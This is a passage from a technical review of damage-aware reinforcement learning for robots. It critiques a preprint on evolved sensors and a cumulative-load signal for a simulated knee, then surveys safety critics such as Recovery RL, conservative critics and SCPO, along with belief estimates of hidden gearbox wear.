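The task reward is r_task, ΔD is the damage increment, and ŷ is the damage that the agent's memory associates with similar situations. Each λ sets the size of a penalty. The paper does not report the λ values, which matter a great deal. If a heavy lift raises the CAT by 0.5 and adds 0.0001 to D, then with λ_CAT = λ_D = 1 the rise in the CAT reduces the reward 5,000 times as much as the damage does.

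The CAT is meant to let an agent avoid damage that it cannot observe. But because the reward includes ΔD, the simulator also penalises the agent directly for real damage. The group's experiments do not include a version without this term, so they do not show whether the CAT could replace the simulator's damage record during training.

The sensor array may also have had access to damage. An appendix lists a "damage proxy" and a "constraint proxy" among the array's readings, and the 16 units of the largest array had an average weight of 0.16 on the damage proxy. The paper does not explain how the simulator computes the damage proxy. If it comes from D, the CAT is partly computed from the quantity it is meant to replace, and a machine without a wear sensor could not compute it.

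### Searching for a sensor

The outer loop uses CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over possible designs. In each generation it draws a batch of designs, scores them, and shifts the distribution towards the best ones. It also adjusts the distribution's shape so that later batches vary more in directions that have helped.

The group's search ran for 20 generations of 16 designs. The inner loop trained a policy for 100,000 steps with each design and for 500,000 steps with the most promising ones. The search scored each design by its policy's results after training:

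J = P − γ_D D_total

P is task performance, D_total is the total damage and γ_D is a weight. Maass and colleagues emphasise that they select sensors for how well a policy learns with them, not for directly minimising damage. This is reasonable, because a sensor could measure damage accurately and still be of little use to a learner, for instance if its signal arrives too late to show which action caused the damage. But the score still favours designs that reduce damage.

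The search was very small for the number of parameters. With 20 readings, each unit has 20 projection weights plus a gain, a threshold, a time constant and a weight in the CAT, so 64 units have 1,536 parameters. The search scored only 320 designs, 16 in each of 20 generations, while the matrix that describes the distribution's shape has about 1.2 million separate entries. The scores are also noisy, since PPO can produce a better or worse policy from the same sensor. With so few scores, the final design probably depends heavily on where the search started. The group compares it with sensors designed by hand but not with an array of random weights, which would have shown how much the search contributed.

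The abstract mentions theoretical guarantees that the search converges, but the paper contains no theorem or proof. It refers instead to existing theory about CMA-ES and to a check that small changes in a design cause only limited changes in its score. The paper describes this check as adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the parameters and comparing 100 pairs of designs at most 0.1 apart. Noise of that size in all 1,536 parameters moves a design by about 0.39, so practically no pair would have been close enough to include.

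The result of the check is not very reassuring either. In 95 per cent of the pairs, the score changed by no more than 2.3 times the distance between the designs, so the scores of two designs 0.1 apart could still differ by 0.23. That is more than the 0.15 difference in average task performance between evolved and hand-designed sensors in the group's later tests.

### Remembering harmful episodes

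The method's *episodic memory* stores short records of harmful moments. It creates a record when the damage increment or the CAT exceeds a set limit. Each record contains the readings, unit outputs and actions around that moment, and the damage δ that followed within ten steps. It also contains a key, which is a list of numbers, such as the average readings and average CAT, that summarises the situation just before the event.

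At each step, the agent builds a key for its present situation and looks up the most similar records, typically five. It then averages the damage that followed them, giving more weight to closer matches:

ŷ = Σ w_i δ_i / Σ w_i, where w_i = 1 / (distance_i + 0.000001)

Suppose the agent finds two records, one at distance 0.1 that led to damage of 0.004 and one at distance 0.3 that led to damage of 0.001. Their weights are the inverses of their distances, 10 and 3.33, so the agent's remembered risk is the weighted average of the two damages, 0.00325.

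If the distances are 0.5 and 1.5, the remembered risk is still 0.00325, because only the ratio between the distances matters. An agent with a few records can therefore receive a penalty in a situation that resembles none of them. It can also receive one for gentle work, because the memory stores only moments with damage or a high CAT, not ordinary light lifts. Although the penalty does not depend on the average distance to the records, the full design lets the policy observe that distance, so it can learn when the records are irrelevant.

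This memory keeps information for longer than the leaky units do, but it records how much damage certain situations caused, not the body's total wear. Two arms with the same recent records receive the same ŷ even if one has done ten times as much work. The agent also deletes its oldest records when the memory is full.

Running the memory on a real robot would be difficult because the first trigger and the stored values of δ both require the true damage increment. The robot could still create records from a high CAT alone, but it would have no damage value to store in them. It could reuse records from the simulator if real wear resembles simulated wear.

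The appendix describes another use of memory that does not appear in the main equations. Once the agent has at least three records for a given body and condition, it replaces the CAT with a mixture of 70 per cent current CAT and 30 per cent average past CAT. This steadies the signal but makes a sudden overload less visible.

### Comparing the body with a healthy one

The method's last component is the *predictive discrepancy*. A model of a healthy body predicts the next readings from the present ones and the action. After the action, the agent measures how far the real readings are from the prediction:

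δ_pred(t) = ‖W (x(t+1) − x̂(t+1))‖

Here x̂ is the prediction, W weights the readings by importance, and the vertical bars denote the Euclidean length of the difference. A sigmoid with its own gain and offset turns this length into a number between 0 and 1, which the agent combines with the rest of the CAT.

Suppose the healthy model predicts a strain of 0.40 and a vibration of 0.30, but the arm's sensors give 0.52 and 0.46. With equal weights of 1, the discrepancy is √(0.12² + 0.16²) = 0.20. With a gain of 20 and an offset of 0.1, the resulting risk is 0.88.

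This part of the CAT comes closest to measuring wear. If a worn gearbox vibrates more under the same load, the discrepancy lasts as long as the wear does, whereas a leaky unit's output fades after a rest. But the discrepancy reflects only wear that changes the readings, and, like motor current, it also responds to a cold gearbox or a heavier box if the model doesn't account for them. Because the signal depends on readings taken after an action, it can warn the agent only about the next one.

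The abstract lists this component as essential, but an appendix calls it optional and the main formula for the CAT does not include it. The paper does not explain how the group trained the healthy model or set the weights, although the strongest damage result depends on this component.

### The simulated bricklayer's knee

The group tested the method on a bricklayer's knee from age 20 to 80. By default, the simulator generates stress, strain and shear from formulas with adjustable parameters. It can also use a detailed model of muscles and bones, but according to the appendix it often falls back on the formulas. The paper does not give the damage function g for the knee, so readers cannot check how closely damage follows the readings.

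The policy sets only one number, the work intensity. It cannot change movement, posture or task, so it can protect the knee only by working less hard. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a damage signal would help an agent find a gentler way to do the same amount of work.

The age factor that the policy observes predicts wear well in this simulator, because stress, strain and shear increase with age and years worked by a set formula. The group trained separate policies for ages 20, 40, 60 and 80, with five training runs for each age. A policy trained only at age 80 starts with the knee the simulator assigns to that age, so nothing a younger policy did can affect the knee's condition. The paper describes a working life of several decades, but its main results compare four sets of policies rather than following one agent over time.

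Several basic facts about the experiment also differ from one part of the paper to another:

| Quantity | Value in one place | Value in another |
|---|---|---|
| Readings per sensor unit | 3 | 20, including proxies for damage and exceeded constraints |
| What the policy observes | CAT and age factor | All readings, all unit outputs, CAT and memory signals |
| CAT of the evolved system from age 20 to 80 | 0.171 to 0.174 | 0.13 to 0.95 |
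| CAT of hand-designed sensors | 0.49 on average, changing by 0.19 with age | 0.176 on average, changing by 0.004 with age |
| Mean action from age 20 to 80 | 0.642 falling to 0.528 | About 0.99 at every age |
| Training steps behind the age comparison | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Reduction in work intensity with age | 18 per cent | 23 per cent |
| Advantage in age-robustness over hand-designed sensors | 15.4 times | 33.1 times |

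Some of these differences may come from separate experiments that the paper does not clearly distinguish. The number of readings affects the interpretation most, because only the 20-reading version could depend on privileged information.

### Comparisons with other methods

Maass and colleagues compared the evolved array with hand-designed sensors and five other methods, with five runs of each. Two of these methods, NSGA-II and MOEA/D, are also evolutionary searches. A third is gradient-based and trains the sensors together with the policy. The last two, constrained PPO and risk-sensitive PPO, have no CAT.

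| Method | CAT efficiency | Change in CAT with age | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES (proposed) | 5.7 | 0.006 | −0.020 |
| Hand-designed rules | 2.1 | 0.189 | −0.052 |
| NSGA-II | 4.2 | 0.012 | −0.045 |
| MOEA/D | 3.8 | 0.018 | −0.048 |
| Gradient-based sensors | 3.2 | 0.15 | −0.038 |
| Constrained PPO | – | – | −0.085 |
| Risk-sensitive PPO | – | – | −0.072 |

The paper does not define CAT efficiency, but the values are close to 1 divided by the average CAT, so the sensor with the lowest output scores best. A broken sensor stuck at 0.01 would have an efficiency of 100. It would also have a perfect score for "age robustness", the group's term for a small change in CAT with age, even though it would miss all the wear that the simulator adds between ages 20 and 80. These two columns therefore do not show that the evolved sensors detect risk better.

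The ablation tests, in which the group removes one component at a time, give another reason for doubt. In these tests, the hand-designed sensors have an average CAT of 0.176, almost the same as the evolved system's, and it hardly changes with age. If both tests used the same hand-designed sensors, the evolved system's advantages in efficiency and age robustness disappear.

Task performance is a better measure because it does not come from the sensor. The evolved array has the highest score, but it leads the gradient-based method by only 0.018. The paper reports p-values below 0.01 for every baseline, and the group says it corrected for multiple comparisons. For the gradient-based method, a Welch test (which compares two averages) using the paper's means and standard deviations gives p of about 0.01 before correction. Correcting for all six comparisons would raise it to about 0.06.

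The comparison also omits the most important measure here, the total damage under each method. Constrained PPO has the lowest task performance, but it is supposed to give up some task reward when its limit requires it. Without knowing the limit and the resulting damage, readers cannot tell whether it performed badly or protected the knee better.

### Removing one component at a time

For the ablations, the group ran the full system and four reduced versions ten times at each of four ages. The full system averaged 0.166 on task performance (standard deviation 0.140). The version with hand-designed sensors scored 0.012, and the version without a CAT scored −0.024.

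These differences are large, but their cause is less clear. The version without a CAT learns from direct damage feedback. If its policy otherwise observes only the age factor, it has almost no information about the present load, and any reasonable load reading might have helped as much as the CAT did. A version that observes raw stress, strain and shear would have tested this.

The results contradict the idea that memory is beneficial. Without memory, the system scored 0.164 at age 20 and 0.488 at age 60, nearly three times the full system's average. Its CAT was higher, at 0.505, but Maass and colleagues do not report its total damage. They acknowledge in their limitations section that the effects of memory were mixed.

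Both no-memory scores also have a standard deviation of 0.000 across ten runs. Separately trained PPO policies would almost never agree to three decimal places. The ten runs may therefore be repeated evaluations of one policy, in which case the paper's p-values overstate the evidence.

The text gives damage totals for only two versions. After ten episodes of 1,000 steps at ages 60 and over, the total was 4.01 ± 1.03 without the predictive component and −0.045 ± 0.001 with it. The group describes this as a 90-fold difference, which is 4.01 divided by 0.045, ignoring the minus sign, but a ratio between a positive and a negative total has no useful meaning.

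If the full system's damage total is negative because of a constant offset in both totals, the difference of about 4 is still valid, and the predictive component was associated with much less damage. If it is negative because of repair, the knee in the full system ended slightly healthier than it began, and readers need to know how the simulator repairs it. A policy that does very little work would also cause almost no damage, and the group does not report the work intensity of the two versions in this test. The direction of the result is plausible, since a policy that can detect when its knee responds abnormally can use that information to ease off, but the size of the effect remains unknown.

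### Working less hard with age

The paper's main claim about behaviour is that policies become more cautious as the knee ages. After 50,000 training steps, mean work intensity was 0.642 at age 20, 0.564 at 40, 0.550 at 60 and 0.528 at 80. The share of actions below an intensity of 0.3, which the group counts as safe, rose from 12.9 to 25.7 per cent. About two-thirds of the decline in mean intensity came between ages 20 and 40, although the group calls the change gradual.

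The standard deviations around these averages, 0.124 at age 20 and 0.103 at age 80, are hard to interpret. If they describe the spread across five training runs, as the paper's general rule states, chance could easily explain the decline, with p about 0.15 instead of the reported value below 0.01.

The standard deviations cannot describe the spread of single actions either. With a mean of 0.642 and a standard deviation of 0.124, at most 11.6 per cent of actions could be below 0.3, whatever the shape of the distribution, but the paper reports 12.9 per cent. The standard deviations could describe the spread across the 100 test episodes at each age. The decline would then be significant, but that calculation treats 20 episodes from the same policy as independent evidence.

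The pattern disappeared with ten times as much training. In an appendix, the group reports that policies trained for 500,000 steps had a mean action of about 0.99 at all four ages, and describes these actions as both near-maximal and protective. On the work-intensity scale, 0.99 means almost full effort. A random policy had a mean action of about 0, which suggests that this test used a scale from −1 to 1, but the group does not explain how that scale relates to work intensity. If the scale is the same at every age, policies with the same mean action at 20 and 80 have not become more cautious.

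The CAT, by contrast, rose sharply in this longer experiment, from a mean of 0.133 at age 20 to 0.261 at 40, 0.855 at 60 and 0.953 at 80. The group takes this as confirmation that the sensors encode the risks of ageing, although elsewhere it presents a CAT that stays flat with age as an achievement. The paper also describes the rise as linear, with an R² of 0.999, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line fit. The four averages give an R² of about 0.91, because nearly three-quarters of the rise comes between ages 40 and 60. The reported slope of 0.0137 per year is the slope between the first and last points.

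Training reduced the CAT by only 5 to 13 per cent compared with a random policy, which had values of about 0.15, 0.30, 0.90 and 1.00 at the same ages. At age 80 the CAT is close to its maximum whatever the policy does. Changing the older policies' behaviour would therefore have barely lowered it, which could explain why their behaviour did not change. To make an old machine work more carefully, a designer needs a signal that still distinguishes gentle from harmful actions when the body is worn.

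Because of these conflicts, the results do not support the claims that policies grow more cautious with age or that the system has advantages in efficiency and age robustness. The paper still offers a workable formula for combining several readings into one signal of recent load. It also gives preliminary evidence that the full system performs its task better than versions without a CAT or with hand-designed sensors, and that comparing the body with a healthy model reduces simulated damage. Its experiments also tested the sensors on two kinds of injured knee. The paper lists the simplified knee and the lack of human data among its limitations, and notes that behaviour is still sensitive to the design of the reward.

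### Missing code and mismatched files

Many of these conflicts would be easy to resolve with the original code and results. Maass and colleagues write that they have released both, and an appendix lists the scripts, folders and model files. However, the preprint refers readers to supplementary material and gives no web address for either. As of June 2026, the preprint's listing on the website of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, had no code link, later version or publication venue. Maass's single-life study of September 2026 does not cite the preprint.

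The printed instructions also describe a single 50,000-step policy for each age, whereas the main text reports five. The command that runs the evolutionary search saves its result in a file for the bricklayer experiment, but the command that draws the paper's figures loads a different file, whose name ends in "multitask_memory_old". Anyone who ran both commands as printed would draw the figures from that file instead of the sensors they had just evolved.

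## Safety critics that predict constraint violations

A safety critic estimates the chance that a constraint violation will follow if the robot takes a proposed action and then continues with its usual policy. The CAT, by contrast, rises with recent load, whatever the controller does next. Researchers developed safety critics for sudden failures, which pose a close and visible danger that slow wear does not.

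### Deriving the safety critic

Let c(t) be 1 if the robot is violating a constraint at step t and 0 otherwise, and suppose that an episode ends at the first violation. The critic estimates the expected discounted sum of these values:

Q_risk(s(t), a(t)) = E[c(t) + γ c(t+1) + γ² c(t+2) + …]

Here s(t) is the state, a(t) is the action, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The first violation ends the episode, so at most one term in the sum is nonzero. If that violation comes k steps from now, the sum is γ^k. Q_risk is therefore the probability of a violation, with later violations given less weight. When γ = 1, it is the probability that a violation will ever happen.

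Separating the first term gives a recursion. If the robot is already in violation, the sum is 1 and nothing follows. Otherwise the first term is 0, and the rest is γ times the same sum started one step later:

Q_risk(s(t), a(t)) = c(t) + (1 − c(t)) γ E[Q_risk(s(t+1), a(t+1))]

Suppose the lifting arm is certain to hit a shelf in three steps and γ is 0.8. The risk is 1 at the collision, 0.8 one step earlier, 0.64 two steps earlier and 0.512 now. If the arm instead stops in time in half of such cases, the risk now is 0.256.

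*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a neural network to satisfy this recursion, using a method from earlier work by Srinivasan and colleagues. For each recorded step, the training program computes the right-hand side using the network's own estimate for the next step. It then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. A collision first raises the estimate for the step just before it, then for the step before that, and so on. *Recovery RL* trains two such networks and uses the higher estimate, so that errors are more likely to overestimate the risk than underestimate it.

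### Rejecting, replacing or penalising an action

When an action's estimated risk exceeds a threshold ε, a robot can reject it and draw another from its policy, or hand control to a recovery policy trained to lower the risk. Researchers can also subtract a multiple of the risk from the reward during training, so the policy itself learns to avoid risky actions.

In 2016, Lipton and colleagues proposed an early learned penalty called *intrinsic fear*. Their agents, playing simple simulated games, could forget how to avoid a catastrophe once their recent experience no longer contained one. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise states within a set number of steps of a catastrophe, and subtracted a multiple of its output from the value the agent was learning. The classifier uses no recursion, and the designer chooses how many steps before a catastrophe count as dangerous.

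A critic can use the simulator's damage state D only if its predictions serve as a penalty during training. A critic that rejects or replaces actions has to run on the deployed robot, where D is not available.

### Recovery RL

Thananjeyan's group gives the robot a task policy, which learns only to do the task, and a recovery policy, which learns only to reduce Q_risk. At each step the task policy proposes an action, and the robot carries it out if its Q_risk is no higher than ε. Otherwise the recovery policy chooses the action. The task policy then learns from the outcome as if its own proposal had caused it. Without this relabelling, the task policy could keep proposing the same unsafe action. When the group tested the method without it, the robot rarely completed its task.

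The group trained the critic and the recovery policy on recorded violations before the robot started its task. It tested the method on six simulated tasks and a physical robot. In the navigation and maze tasks, a point must reach a goal without hitting anything. In the extraction tasks, a gripper must lift a red block without tipping any block by 15 degrees or more.

| Task | Recorded steps | Steps with a violation | γ | ε | Longest warning, in steps |
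|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 5 |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 2 |
| Block extraction | 20,000 | 363 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 |
| Block extraction with a moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 8 |
| Maze from camera images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Physical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 |

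The last column, calculated from γ and ε, gives the largest number of steps ahead at which the discounted risk of a violation that is certain to happen still exceeds the threshold. For Navigation 1, 0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33, which is above 0.30, but the sixth power is 0.26. With these settings, the robot reacts two to eight steps before a collision that is otherwise certain to happen. The group found that a very high γ spreads the estimated risk over so much of the space that safe and unsafe states become hard to tell apart.

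The baselines were an unconstrained learner and five earlier methods for safe learning. Four of the five used the same kind of pretrained critic as a penalty, either alone or combined with rejection. The comparison is therefore a fair test of different ways to use a risk estimate. Recovery RL, which hands over to a recovery policy, worked best. By the group's measure, it was 2 to 20 times as efficient as the next best method in simulation. In the extraction tasks, it did worse when the recovery policy acted directly on the critic's estimates than when it planned ahead with a learned model of the robot's movements.

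The efficiency measure is the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of violations plus one, so a robot can score well despite many violations. A robot with 10 successes and no violations scores 11, while one with 1,000 successes and 99 violations scores about 10. The paper also plots violations separately, and Recovery RL is among the methods with the fewest in every simulated task. Where another method had fewer, it also completed the task less often.

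### Learning on a surgical robot

The physical robot was a da Vinci Research Kit, a cable-driven surgical arm. It had to learn from overhead camera images to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching red 3D-printed obstacles. The group ran Recovery RL, the unconstrained learner and one penalty method three times each. Recovery RL was about three times as efficient as the better of the other two. It also had more successes and fewer violations in a second task, where the arm had to avoid an invisible zone.

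Three runs are few, but the arm learned on real hardware, which is rare in this field. The timing of the violations is more informative. In simulated block extraction, at least 95 per cent of violations happened while the recovery policy was in control, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy could not avert it. In the physical obstacle task, none did. Every violation there followed an action that the critic had rated as acceptable, and the group identifies the critic's quality as the bottleneck.

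### Conservative Safety Critics

A critic is most likely to underestimate the risk of actions that the robot has rarely tried. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) raise these estimates by adding a term to the critic's training. The term increases the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and decreases it for actions in the recorded data. The two effects cancel for actions that are equally common under the policy and in the data, but the critic overestimates the risk of actions that the policy favours and the robot has seldom taken.

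The robot then draws up to 100 actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. According to the paper, it does so even if all of them exceed the threshold, so the threshold does not affect the choice. The policy also learns under a limit on its average risk.

The group tested the method on five simulated tasks. Two involve steering through a maze with traps, two involve pushing a block with a Franka Panda arm, and one involves walking a four-legged Laikago robot without letting it fall. The baselines were an unconstrained learner, the same learner with a penalty of 10 for each failure, constrained policy optimisation, and a safety critic that uses an ensemble of networks instead of deliberate overestimation. With four runs per method and a limit of 0.03 failures per episode, the conservative critic reduced the failure rate by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier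 safe methods and achieved similar or better task rewards.

It did not stop the robots from failing quite often early in training, even with the limit at zero. The average dropped below the limits only after about 500 episodes of up to 500 steps each. The group explains that the critic learns only from failures, so some have to happen first.

The paper also proves an upper limit on the failure probability after each update, but the proof requires the critic to overestimate risk by enough to cover the change in the policy. With γ = 0.99, a commonly used limit of 0.01 on the size of each update, and the paper's worst-case assumption, the critic would have to overestimate risk by more than 28, but its output cannot exceed 1. The guarantee would apply only to much smaller updates, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

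The maze tasks most closely resemble gear wear because harm accumulates. The agent has a health counter that drops with every step it spends in a trap, and it fails when the counter reaches zero. But unlike the arm, which wears its gears whenever it lifts anything, the agent can finish its task unharmed by avoiding the traps.

### Predicting falls within half a second

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (October 2026) return to predicting over a fixed number of steps, as in intrinsic fear. They train a critic to estimate the probability that a walking robot will stay upright for the next H steps. The simulator labels a state as unsafe if the robot falls within those H steps. The label's weight is multiplied by 0.95 for each step before the fall, so a fall 25 steps away has 28 per cent of the full weight.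 The researchers train five critics and rely on the more pessimistic ones.

The robot corrects a risky action rather than rejecting it, making the smallest change that brings the predicted safety up to the required level. Suppose the predicted safety rises by 2 for each unit of a motor command, and the command has to contribute at least 1. A proposed command of 0.2 would contribute only 0.4, so the robot raises it to 0.5. During training, the policy also receives a small penalty when its actions need correcting, so it learns to propose safer ones.

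The tests used a simulated Unitree Go2 with random pushes, noisy actions and uneven ground. The new method generally completed more episodes without a fall than ordinary PPO did, and more than PPO with a learned filter that looks only one step ahead. The group also compared its critic with SafeFall, a 2025 method that predicts when a humanoid robot is about to fall so that a second policy can soften the landing. In the group's own implementation on the Go2, the results were:

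| Measure | New critic, flat ground | SafeFall, flat ground | New critic, uneven ground | SafeFall, uneven ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average warning before a fall, in steps | 30.0 | 12.1 | 24.8 | 16.8 |
| Unsafe episodes rated safe | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Safe episodes rated unsafe | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Accuracy | 61.6% | 62.0% | 58.0% | 54.8% |

The new critic gave earlier warnings and missed fewer falls, but it raised more false alarms. The exact values are doubtful because the error rates are inconsistent with the accuracy. On flat ground, the new critic's accuracy should be above 92 per cent if it misjudged 8.0 per cent of unsafe episodes and 7.4 per cent of safe ones, or about 85 per cent if these are percentages of all episodes.

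The average warning of 30 steps is also puzzling, because it is longer than the prediction horizon H. The text recommends H = 25, or half a second, while the list of settings gives H = 5. With either value, the critic often raised the alarm in states labelled safe. This may be because the group draws 80 per cent of each training batch from unsafe examples. If only 5 per cent of all states are unsafe, a state with a true risk of 0.01 would get a predicted risk of about 0.43, ignoring the lower weights for distant falls, which reduce the effect. The output is then a useful alarm but not a probability, so engineers have to find a suitable threshold by testing.

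With a horizon of H = 50, or one second, the robot tended to do worse than with moderate horizons, because distant falls are harder to predict and the critic became too cautious. Half a second may be enough time to recover from a stumble.

### What violation labels cost

A simulator can label violations automatically, but on a physical robot someone has to cause them and a sensor has to detect them. Thananjeyan's group collected the surgical robot's 6,000 recorded steps by repeatedly steering the arm towards the nearest obstacle. It also had to train a neural network to detect collisions from the robot's electrical current and joint positions. Any mistakes by this network would have given the critic wrong labels.

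In simulated block extraction, Recovery RL still worked well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000. If violations were as common in the smaller set as in the larger one, the smaller set contained about 18 of them.

Eighteen collisions with a plastic obstacle are easy to produce, but wearing out eighteen gearboxes, at 611,000 lifts each, would take a single arm about 11 million lifts, or five and a half years. Bonsergent-Brachet's group had only five confirmed failures. Labels based on a torque limit are available much sooner, but they miss the wear from lighter lifts.

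In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024) create the labels in simulation, so no physical robot has to collide. They start a simulated arm in a random state, apply a random action and let a backup policy try to avoid obstacles for a set number of steps. If the arm still collides, the action gets a risk label of 1. A network learns to predict these labels, and the backup policy takes over when the predicted risk is too high.

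Starting episodes with gearboxes close to D = 1 could similarly produce any number of simulated failures, but the labels would depend entirely on the simulator's damage equation. The backup policy is also a problem, because an arm can always prevent further wear by stopping. If the label records whether the backup policy can still prevent a failure, every heavy lift except the last one counts as safe.

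Recovery RL has the opposite problem when damage is permanent. Its recovery policy can steer an arm away from a wall and then return control to the task policy, but it cannot repair a worn gear. Once wear has pushed the risk of every useful lift above the threshold, the recovery policy stays in control permanently. The threshold therefore determines when the robot stops doing useful work, but gives no guidance on how to spread the wear over the gearbox's life.

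### A failure 500 steps away

With γ = 0.99, a critic assigns a value of only about 0.007 to a gearbox failure that is certain to happen in 500 steps. The lowest threshold in the Recovery RL experiments is 0.05, so the robot would not react until the failure was 298 steps away. With the highest threshold, 0.35, it would not react until the failure was 104 steps away.

Raising γ to 0.998 lifts the estimate to 0.37, but the critic then has trouble telling actions apart. In the earlier example, a heavy lift does as much damage as eight light ones, so choosing one heavy lift brings the failure seven steps closer and raises the estimate only from 0.368 to 0.373. A neural network can easily make an error larger than this 0.005 difference, and a new gearbox with 611,000 lifts left would require far more precision. At γ = 1, the critic would give every action a risk of 1 if the arm never stopped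 working, because every gearbox eventually fails.

A penalty for failure has the same weakness. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate how large it has to be. They assume that once a failure has become unavoidable, it happens within H steps, and that the agent then pays a penalty C at every step forever. The agent prefers safe actions if

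C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C has to exceed 0.11 for H = 10, the horizon the group used in its experiments. For H = 500 it has to exceed 151, and for H = 2,000 more than 500 million. Penalties of that size would make learning very unstable.

One way to avoid discounting is to label whole runs. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, Zhang and Guo (2022) train a classifier to distinguish steps from runs that ended in an unsafe state from steps drawn from all runs. An early step in a failed run gets the same label as a late one. They use the predicted risk as a penalty and stop a run when the risk passes a threshold. Their analysis assumes that risk rises linearly until the failure, so with a starting risk of 0 and a threshold of 0.5, a robot that would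 fail at step 500 would stop at step 250. A linear rise fits steady wear better than γ^k does. But if the simulator runs every gearbox until it breaks, all runs end in failure, so the two sets of steps have the same distribution and the classifier can't separate them.

A damage budget is a better solution, with the critic trained on the damage added at each step. A heavy lift then immediately adds 0.000008 and a light one 0.000001, and the critic can predict the damage for the rest of the shift without discounting. The critic can learn before a gearbox fails, but its training requires a damage value for every step. Thananjeyan and colleagues chose labels of 0 and 1 partly because they are easier to provide than graded values.

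### Two bodies with the same observation

A critic also goes wrong when its input leaves out the wear. Suppose a certain lift has a failure risk of 0.01 on a fresh arm and 0.40 on a worn one. The two arms produce identical observations, and 90 per cent of the training data come from fresh arms. The critic can give only one estimate q for both, and training minimises the average squared error:

0.9 (q − 0.01)² + 0.1 (q − 0.40)²

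The minimum is the weighted average, 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.049. This overstates the fresh arm's risk about fivefold and understates the worn arm's risk about eightfold. Because 0.049 is below the threshold of 0.05, both arms attempt the lift. If 1,000 arms attempt it, about 49 fail, and about 40 of those are among the 100 worn arms.

More training data would not help, because 0.049 is the correct average for this observation. Lowering the threshold to 0.04 would protect the worn arms but also stop the 900 fresh ones from making a lift that is safe for them. The estimate would also become wrong if the mix of arms changed after training. If half the arms were worn, the true average would rise to 0.205, but the critic would still give 0.049.

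Giving D to the critic during training corrects its estimates to 0.01 and 0.40. But a policy that doesn't receive D learns from the average of the two penalties, which is still 0.049 times the penalty's weight.

### Adding the spent budget to the observation

A controller that keeps a running total of damage can observe how much of its budget it has used. In *SCPO*, Mhamed and Gu (2023) use a small example to show why this matters. In a ten-step episode with a cost budget of 5, an agent can leave a state or stay in it at a cost of 1 per step. The best plan is to stay for five steps and then leave. An agent that sees only its current state cannot follow this plan, because the state looks the same on the first step as on the fifth. Mhamed and Gu therefore add the spent cost, divided by the budget, to the observation.

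For the lifting arm, suppose the budget is 0.009 per day. By noon the arm has made 2,500 light lifts and 400 heavy ones, which together have used 0.0057, so the added reading is 0.63. The 2,500 light lifts planned for the afternoon will use another 0.0025. That leaves 0.0008, enough for 100 more heavy lifts.

The counter solves the problem only if the machine can measure the cost. If this gearbox wears twice as fast as the designers assumed, the arm has used 0.0114 by noon and is 27 per cent over its budget, while the counter still shows only 0.63 of the budget used. The controller also needs the total from the start of the gearbox's life, including any wear that predates the counter.

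Two other features of SCPO are less suited to handling wear. Its critic estimates the probability that the agent will stay within the budget, and training multiplies the reward by this probability. An action worth 10 points that exceeds the budget half the time still counts for 5, more than a safe action worth 1. To address this, Mhamed and Gu raise the probability to a higher power. With a power of 4, the risky action counts for only 0.625, less than the safe one.

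The other problem is that once the agent exceeds the budget, its probability of staying within it is zero, so it gets no reward whether it works gently or violently. Mhamed and Gu also cap the added reading just above 1, reasoning that the agent's behaviour should no longer change once it has reached the limit. But a gearbox that has exceeded its daily budget can still suffer much more damage, so a designer would need to keep penalising further damage.

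### Pessimistic estimates and past readings

Without a reliable counter, a designer can make the critic more pessimistic. Doubling its estimate gives 0.098 for both arms, so both stop. Like a lower threshold, this protects worn arms but stops fresh ones unnecessarily. The method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues also addresses a different kind of uncertainty, since it raises the estimated risk of actions that are rare in the data. Heavy lifts on worn arms can be common in the data, and the critic may still be unable to distinguish them from heavy lifts on fresh arms.

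An ensemble has a similar limit. The predictions of the five critics in Ju and colleagues' ensemble differ when the critics have been trained on too few examples of a situation. With enough data from both arms, all five would converge on 0.049.

A *distributional* critic predicts the full distribution of possible outcomes instead of only their average. This adds no information when the only outcomes are failure and no failure, because a risk of 0.049 for every arm produces the same distribution as the mixture of 0.01 and 0.40. It does help when damage is graded. Suppose a month's work adds 0.01 to D on a fresh arm and 0.04 on a worn one. The average is 0.013, but the distribution shows that one arm in ten suffers 0.04, so a designer can set the limit for that worst tenth. The critic needs a damage value for every step to learn this distribution, and it still cannot identify which arm is worn.

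The critic can treat the two arms differently only if it has evidence about each arm, which past readings can provide. If readings from an arm's recent movements raise the probability of wear from 10 to 60 per cent, the estimated risk of the lift rises from 0.049 to 0.244, and the robot rejects it. If they lower the probability to 2 per cent, the risk falls to 0.018 and the lift can go ahead. This works only if wear changes the readings in a recognisable way.

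## Estimating hidden wear from past readings

A controller that cannot read the damage state D can keep a *belief* about it, which is a probability for each possible value of D. It updates this belief after each action and reading. Pham, Aikins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Adaptive Compensation for Robotic Joint Failures Using Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* that the belief is all an agent needs from its history to choose the next action.

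### Updating a belief

Each update first shifts the possible values of D upwards by the damage the action is expected to do. It then multiplies the probability of each value by the likelihood of the new reading at that value, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

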